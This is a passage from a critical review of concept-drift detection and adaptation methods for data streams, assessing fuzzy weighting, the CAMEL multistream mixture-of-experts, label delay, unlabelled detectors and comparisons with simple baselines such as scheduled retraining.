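The membership formula depends only on when an item arrived, so it is a time-decay weight, which people also use without fuzzy set theory. Calling it a "recency weight" would not change the results. The fuzzy description may have suggested the idea, and it could contribute more if membership also depended on an item's features or on the noise set. The researchers did not compare this curve with an alternative, such as exponential decay, in the same detector, so they have not shown that this particular curve is valuable.

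The ECDD results are an indirect check on whether recency is what matters. If it is, ECDD should gain little because it already favours recent errors, and it gained 0.15 points or less on three of the four datasets. DDM gives old and new errors equal weight, so it had more to gain. However, fuzzy DDM beat HDDM-W on three of the four datasets, so its weighting is at least competitive. HDDM-W also uses a different statistical test, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the weights. Liu and colleagues also didn't separate the effect of weighting the errors from that of weighting the training data.

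### Fuzzy clustering for regression

Most of the methods so far predict a class, such as spam or not spam. Drift researchers have given less attention to regression, which predicts a number, such as tomorrow's electricity demand. *A fuzzy kernel c-means clustering model for handling concept drift in regression* (2017) attributes this partly to the complexity of combining regression with drift handling. Its method combines fuzzy clustering with lazy learning, which stores examples and leaves most of the computation until a prediction is requested. Song, Lu and colleagues also used fuzzy clustering for this problem in *Fuzzy Clustering-Based Adaptive Regression for Drifting Data Streams* (2020).

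In standard fuzzy c-means clustering, an item belongs to every cluster, but more strongly to those with nearer centres. With the usual settings, its memberships are proportional to one over the squared distance. If there are two clusters, with centres at distances 1 and 2 from the item, the memberships are in the ratio 1 to 1/4, so they are 0.8 and 0.2. The kernel version measures distance after transforming the data, which lets it find clusters with more complicated shapes.

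A regression method can use these memberships to blend predictions. If the prediction from the nearer cluster's data is a demand of 100 and the prediction from the other's is 120, the blend is $0.8\times100+0.2\times120=104$. With hard clusters, the prediction would be 100 and would jump to 120 once the item crossed the midpoint.

Unlike in the fuzzy time window, membership here depends on an item's features, so two items that arrive at the same time can have different memberships. No time-decay weight could reproduce this. A fair test would compare such a method with the same method using hard clusters.

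### Learning from several streams

Many organisations collect several related data streams. A city might have traffic sensors, weather reports and public transport records, which drift at different times but can help to predict one another. Much of the group's work on such streams transfers knowledge from those with labels to one without. OBAL weights the labelled streams to account for drift, while BFSRL learns a fuzzy representation that the streams share. *Drift-aware Collaborative Assistance Mixture of Experts for Heterogeneous Multistream Learning* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) later reported OBAL 1.4 points ahead of BFSRL on one synthetic dataset and 0.3 points behind on another, so the fuzzy method had no clear advantage. In 2024 and 2025, Zhou, Lu and colleagues instead developed methods that use graphs and monitor the model's loss for changes.

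OBAL and BFSRL require every stream to have the same features and labels, but traffic sensors and weather reports have different ones. CAMEL, a method by Yu and colleagues, drops this requirement. It is a mixture of experts, a set of small neural networks whose outputs another network combines.

Each stream has its own system. A feature extractor turns the stream's data, whatever its form, into a list of numbers of a standard length. Private experts, each trained on that stream alone, process this list. An assistance expert also uses data from the other streams, through attention, which gives more weight to whatever is most relevant to the current item. A routing network sets the weight of each expert's output. The private experts might get a total weight of 0.7 and the assistance expert 0.3, though the assistance expert might get almost none if the other streams don't help. A final layer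 turns the combined output into one of the stream's own labels.

CAMEL tests itself on each window of data, usually 100 items, before training on it. It adds a private expert only if both the stream's features have shifted and its accuracy has dropped significantly. It then freezes the older experts so that training can't overwrite what they learned, and removes experts that the routing network hardly uses.

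Requiring both signals avoids rebuilding a model after a harmless virtual drift, but a feature-based detector can miss a purely real drift like that of the moving line. CAMEL may then add no expert, however far accuracy falls, and have to rely on its ordinary training. On a dataset of television news, accuracy swung widely while the number of experts stayed constant. Yu and colleagues take this as proof that CAMEL correctly ignored noise, but they list the drift in that data as unknown, so real drift that the detector missed could have caused some of the swings.

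They tested CAMEL on eight sets of three streams each, and report that it had the best average accuracy on all but a synthetic set called Tree. There it scored 66.84%, while IWE, an ensemble that learns each stream separately, scored 68.07%. Its margins elsewhere were modest. On a synthetic set with different features in each stream, it averaged 81.87%, against 80.04% for the next best method. SRP, another single-stream ensemble, did better than CAMEL on one of the three streams in that set, by 70.05% to 67.73%. On weather data, CAMEL averaged 79.92%, against 79.02% for SRP.

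Yu and colleagues also built CAMEL up one part at a time, which shows where its accuracy comes from:

| Version (average accuracy, %) | Different features | Different labels | Weather | Credit card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain fully on each window | 75.36 | 42.70 | 73.57 | 75.18 |
| Update the model instead | 78.90 | 51.55 | 76.68 | 77.08 |
| Also add and remove experts | 80.06 | 51.50 | 78.47 | 79.93 |
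| Also use the other streams | 81.87 | 53.00 | 79.92 | 80.91 |

In their own figures, the largest improvement came from updating the model instead of retraining it in three of the four data sets, and from adding and removing experts in the credit card set. Learning from the other streams added between 1.0 and 1.8 points, although they write that it brought the largest improvement.

Even that gain may be partly due to something else. The largest improvement from using other streams, 1.8 points, was on the set with different features, which combines three separate synthetic benchmarks. If the generators ran independently, as they normally do, one stream contains no information about the labels in another. In that case, the assistance expert may have helped only by making the network larger. Replacing the other streams with random numbers would be an easy test.

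Yu and colleagues acknowledge that CAMEL is weaker on recurring drift. Freezing an expert preserves an old concept, but if that concept is absent for long enough, the routing network may stop using the expert, and CAMEL will then delete it. Yu and colleagues plan to look for ways to reactivate frozen experts and to reduce the overhead of changing the network while it runs.

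## Whether the methods make deployed models more reliable

Drift detection and adaptation methods, however good, help a deployed model only if four things are true: the model receives data that differ from its training data, the difference makes it less accurate, the detector flags the change soon enough for someone to act, and adapting the model restores accuracy better than a simpler routine would.

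### Does change do harm?

The safest claim is that data change over time. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, lists consumption habits, seasons and unexpected events as causes of drift in electricity prices in New South Wales. Lawmakers also expect deployed models to need monitoring. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor the systems' performance throughout their lifetime.

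The effect of a change on a model's accuracy varies much more. In *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), Minato, Popineau and colleagues at Université Paris-Saclay estimated how much a model's error rate shifted at the known changes in several benchmark streams. In one stream of insect data with five abrupt changes, the error rate rose by 68 and 24 percentage points at two of them but fell by 13 to 27 points at the other three. The error rate hardly shifted on three versions of a bank-fraud benchmark.

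The fraud result may be less reassuring than it looks because fraud is rare. If 1% of applications are fraudulent and a model's catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, its overall error rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points. A steady error rate can therefore hide serious harm, although some drifts do no harm. These results come from recorded benchmarks, which can't show how often deployed models get worse.

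### Waiting for the true answer

A detector that monitors prediction errors can't react before the true labels arrive. A bank that predicts whether borrowers will default within a year may wait the whole year for those labels, and it never gets them for the applicants it turned down.

In the earlier example, a model's error rate jumps from 10% to 20%, and the Drift Detection Method needed about 240 labelled items to raise an alarm. If the model makes 100 predictions a day and each label takes 90 days to arrive, the alarm comes around day 92. By then the model has made about 9,200 predictions and about 920 extra errors. With immediate labels, the alarm would have come on the third day, after about 24 extra errors. With the 90-day delay, a more sensitive statistic could raise the alarm at most two or three days earlier.

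In their 2018 review, Lu and colleagues found that most methods assume labels are either available after the prediction or extremely delayed. Very few researchers had worked on detecting and adapting to drift with few or no labels. The review describes one approach, active learning, in which a program chooses which items people should label within a fixed budget. The group's own prediction-uncertainty index, published six years later, still needs a label for every item.

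#### Detecting drift without labels

A detector that uses only inputs avoids the wait for labels, but it can't detect purely real drift and may raise alarms over harmless changes. Sá Neves, Lourenço and colleagues (2026), from the Polytechnic of Porto and the University of Texas at Austin, tried to overcome these limits by using the model itself in *Pitfalls of Unlabeled Disagreement-Based Drift Detection in Streaming Tree Ensembles*. Their method splits each new batch in half and trains a separate copy of the ensemble on each half, using the ensemble's own predictions reversed as labels, so that "spam" becomes "not spam". It then measures how often the members of each copy disagree with one another, and raises an alarm if the pattern of disagreement differs significantly between the copies.

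Sá Neves and colleagues compared this method with eleven detectors on synthetic streams of 90,000 items, each with five drifts. It worked fairly well with ensembles of neural networks but poorly with decision trees, which are the usual choice for streams of tabular data. On one SEA stream with abrupt drift, the average delay was 365 items with neural networks and 2,025 with trees. The researchers attribute the trees' poor results to their rigidity, because trees learn mainly by growing new branches and rarely revise old ones.

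BNDM, one of the eleven other detectors compared, comes from Sydney. Xuan, Lu and Zhang published it in 2021, and it needs no labels. On the same SEA stream, it detected the drifts after an average of 173 items, with no false alarms. This is surprising because drift in SEA normally changes only the labels, which BNDM doesn't use. Sá Neves and colleagues do not explain the result. Across the ten streams with abrupt drift in their results, BNDM raised 202 false alarms, while HDDM-A, which monitors the error rate, raised 25.

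BNDM did worst on two streams with a rotating boundary, where its delay averaged 1,893 items and it raised 40 false alarms on each. The researchers counted an alarm as false if it came more than 7,500 items after a drift. That leaves about 52,500 items in which a false alarm could occur, so BNDM raised one roughly every 1,300 items. A program that raised alarms at random at that rate would raise its first alarm about 1,300 items after each drift on average, so BNDM did no better than chance on these streams.

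The paper cites the group's prediction-uncertainty detector but does not test it. It warns that such uncertainty estimates may be unreliable when a model keeps adapting.

### When the model recovers before the alarm

Immediate labels don't guarantee an alarm either. Minato and colleagues studied monitors that add up evidence of extra errors, such as

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-p_0-\delta).$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, $p_0$ is the normal error rate, and $\delta$ is a small tolerance. The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$. If the error rate jumps by 33 points and $\delta$ is 0.01, the sum grows by about 0.32 per item and reaches a threshold of 50 after about 156 items. But if the model relearns within 100 items, the sum peaks at about 32 and then shrinks.

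The researchers paired this monitor with an Adaptive Random Forest, an ensemble of decision trees that replaces a tree when an internal detector finds drift. At a threshold of 50, the monitor detected none of 100 such jumps. When the researchers stopped the forest from replacing trees, the monitor detected 49. The existing trees still learned from each new item, and this learning accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in extra errors.

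Larger changes can be harder to detect because the forest adapts to them faster. At a threshold of 25, the monitor detected about 92% of jumps of 33 points but only 4% of jumps of 50 points. A threshold of 8 worked for any jump above 15 points but caused too many false alarms once the data contained noise. Minato and colleagues note that SEA's jumps never exceed 21 points, which helps explain why earlier tests did not reveal the problem.

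They found the same effect on simulated financial data. The Page-Hinkley test detected 932 of 1,080 changes when it monitored a simple decision tree and none when it monitored the forest. ADWIN, which doesn't accumulate evidence in this way, still worked well with the forest. On a noisy insect stream with one true change, however, Page-Hinkley raised 86 alarms with the forest and 7 with the simple tree, because the forest kept replacing trees needlessly and each untrained replacement caused a burst of errors.

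Minato and colleagues tested none of the Sydney detectors and cite the group's review only as a survey. They argue that the Drift Detection Method and ECDD share the weakness. If so, the group's fuzzy versions of both probably do too. The prediction-uncertainty detector should be less affected because it works on chunks of about 1,000 items, and a model that learns only between chunks can't recover before the first chunk of errors is complete.

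A missed alarm has little effect on accuracy if the model has already recovered. It matters more to people who need to know that something changed, such as a fraud team facing a new kind of attack. Minato and colleagues restored the alarms by using a forest without the internal detectors, but after the most severe change that forest was about 74.5% accurate, compared with 98.5% for the adaptive forest.

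### Few labels and new classes

The Sydney group has since worked on streams where labels are scarce. *Generalized Incremental Learning under Concept Drift across Evolving Data Streams* (Yu, Lu and Zhang, 2026) also deals with new classes that keep appearing, as when an online shop adds product categories while the style of its pictures changes. The model starts with plenty of labelled images, then gets only five labelled examples of each new class and has to classify a separate, unlabelled stream whose distribution drifts.

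The model represents each class by a prototype, the average of its examples' features. Five examples give an unreliable average, so the method pulls a new prototype towards those of similar, well-known classes:

$$\bar{c}_{new}=\alpha c_{new}+(1-\alpha)\sum_b w_b c_b.$$

Here $c_{new}$ is the average of the five examples, the $c_b$ are the prototypes of the original classes, and the weights $w_b$ are larger for more similar classes. If the five photographs of a leopard are unusual, the prototypes for tigers and lions help to correct for that. The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight the method gives the new examples.

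To handle drift, the method adjusts the model to make its predictions on the unlabelled images more confident. It ignores images on which the model is very unsure, and it looks for parameter settings where a small change would not make the predictions much less confident. If the model becomes suspiciously confident overall, the method resets it.

Yu and colleagues simulated drift by corrupting images with noise, blur, fog and similar effects, usually a different one at each stage. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs, they began with 60 classes and added five at each of eight stages. Their method averaged 39.7% accuracy, compared with 34.9% for TEEN, the best earlier method for learning new classes from few examples. At the last stage, its accuracy was 20.4% and TEEN's was 10.5%. Its final accuracy on two other image sets was 20.8% and 26.0%. These are clear improvements on a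 very hard task, but few organisations could rely on a model that misclassifies 74% to 80% of images.

The new adaptation step contributes little of the improvement. When Yu and colleagues kept the prototypes but replaced their adaptation step with existing methods, the best of these came within 0.7 points of theirs on all three image sets. They write that their method did best at every stage on two of the sets, but on one of those two, an existing method called GSAM did better at two stages.

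The drift in these tests is also virtual, since blurring a photo of a cat doesn't change its correct label. That suits a method that trains on its own confident predictions. Under real drift, those predictions could be wrong, and training on them would reinforce the mistake. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method has no drift detector, so it may update the model unnecessarily.

The group has also begun to apply the idea of drift to larger models. Pengqian Lu and colleagues cite work by Yang, Jie Lu and Yu on large language models that handle several kinds of data. Labels are an even bigger problem for these models because a free-text answer often can't be marked simply right or wrong, so an error-rate detector has no obvious errors to count.

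### Does adaptation beat simple rules?

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly when drifts start and end in real data streams, and that some streams mix several types of drift. Researchers therefore usually judge a method on real data by the accuracy of the resulting model. This measure can be very misleading, as the most popular dataset in the field shows.

The Electricity dataset records whether the price in New South Wales went up or down in each of 45,312 half-hours. Always guessing "down" is right 57.5% of the time. But prices rise and fall in long runs, so repeating the last label is right 85.3% of the time. Žliobaitė tested eleven learning algorithms, most of them adaptive, and only two did better than that. Eleven of the seventeen accuracies she collected from published papers were below 85.3%.

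She also showed that a worthless detector can look good on this dataset. For example, a detector could raise alarms at random, with each alarm restarting a classifier that ignores the inputs and predicts whichever label has been more common since the last restart. With no restarts, the classifier scores 58%. The more often it restarts, the closer it comes to 85%, though the alarms have nothing to do with drift. *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017) shows more generally that a procedure that detects no change can raise accuracy, and advises against judging detectors only by how well the models attached to them perform.

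These warnings affect how to read the Sydney results. On the Electricity dataset, the Drift Detection Method did worse than a rule that repeats the last label, and adding the group's fuzzy time window raised it to just above that rule. On the Kappa-Temporal scale, where the rule scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, the method with the fuzzy window scores about 0.04 and fuzzy ECDD scores about 0.11.

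Some other accuracies reported from Sydney should be compared with a less demanding baseline. Pengqian Lu and colleagues report about 72% at best on Electricity with naive Bayes, but their models predict a whole chunk before seeing any of its labels. A chunk of 1,000 half-hours lasts almost three weeks, so the model can't copy the label from half an hour ago. A fairer baseline would copy the label for the same time of day from the last labelled day, since Žliobaitė found that the labels follow a daily cycle. The wait for labels doesn't excuse the weak results on the flight-delay data. With only two classes, always guessing the more common one must be right at least half the time, yet several of the older detectors scored below 50% with naive Bayes.

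When labels arrive immediately, methods with no drift detector can do very well. In *In-Context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models*, Lourenço, Gama and colleagues (2025) used TabPFN, a neural network that other researchers had already trained on a huge number of artificial tables. They never retrained the network, but supplied it with up to 1,000 stored examples, mostly the latest, for each prediction. It scored 91.7% on Electricity, or about 0.44 on the Kappa-Temporal scale, against 87.9% for an Adaptive Random Forest.

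#### Resetting on a schedule

The most relevant rival for many organisations is to retrain at regular intervals. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, compared drift detectors with this and other simple strategies on eleven real or partly real streams. These are some of their accuracies, in per cent, for naive Bayes models that start again from scratch either after an alarm or on a schedule:

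| Strategy | Electricity | Forest cover | Insects (abrupt) | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last label | 84.8 | 91.4 | 25.0 | 90.2 |
| Guess the commoner class | 57.4 | 56.6 | 17.7 | 92.3 |
| Never reset the model | 76.3 | 56.6 | 53.6 | 73.8 |
| Reset after a DDM alarm | 82.4 | 79.3 | 61.2 | 89.9 |
| Reset after an ADWIN alarm | 82.3 | 71.4 | 63.2 | 85.7 |
| Reset on a schedule | 86.3 | 81.5 | 54.2 | 91.9 |

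The schedule did better than the Drift Detection Method (DDM) on nine of the eleven streams. The other two were insect streams, where the detector was well ahead. With decision trees, the detector did better on seven of the eleven. Trees may take longer to relearn after a reset, which would make unnecessary resets more harmful. Gower-Winter and colleagues report that ordinary batch methods, such as random forests, often did better than models with drift detection, and that the choice of model often mattered more than whether it handled drift. They did not test any Sydney detector.

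They go further and call drift detection "ill-posed", partly because nobody can verify most alarms on real data. They are right that a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that a detector found a real drift. But someone running a model mainly needs to know whether acting on the alarms works better than ignoring them or retraining every month, and they can judge that by accuracy and cost without knowing when drift occurred. The group's dynamic threshold makes part of this comparison by testing an adapted model against the unchanged one after each alarm. However, the eleven methods that Pengqian Lu and colleagues chose for comparison did not include resetting on a schedule.

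Evaluation has been slow to improve. Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, writes that researchers still have no unified way to evaluate drift detection, and that classification accuracy may not reliably reflect detection quality. *AIBL* (2026) still tests a method on the Electricity dataset, though it reasonably omits recovery times because the dates of the drifts are unknown.

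### Outside the laboratory

The Sydney group tested its competence models, uncertainty index, dynamic threshold and CAMEL on recorded or synthetic data. In such tests, needless retraining uses only computing time, and nobody has to check the new model before it makes decisions about people. A convincing trial would run one of these methods alongside an organisation's usual retraining schedule, using each label only once it would be available in practice.

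Even a detector that passed such a trial would miss errors that were there from the start, because it compares the present only with the past. The earlier model that puts the line at 8, when it has always been at 9, gets 8.5% of cases wrong in its first week and 8.5% a year later. Nothing has drifted, so a perfect detector raises no alarm. It would also raise no alarm for a lending model that learned from unfair decisions and still receives labels from the people who made them. That model's measured error rate may be low as well as steady, and only a check against some independent standard would reveal the problem.
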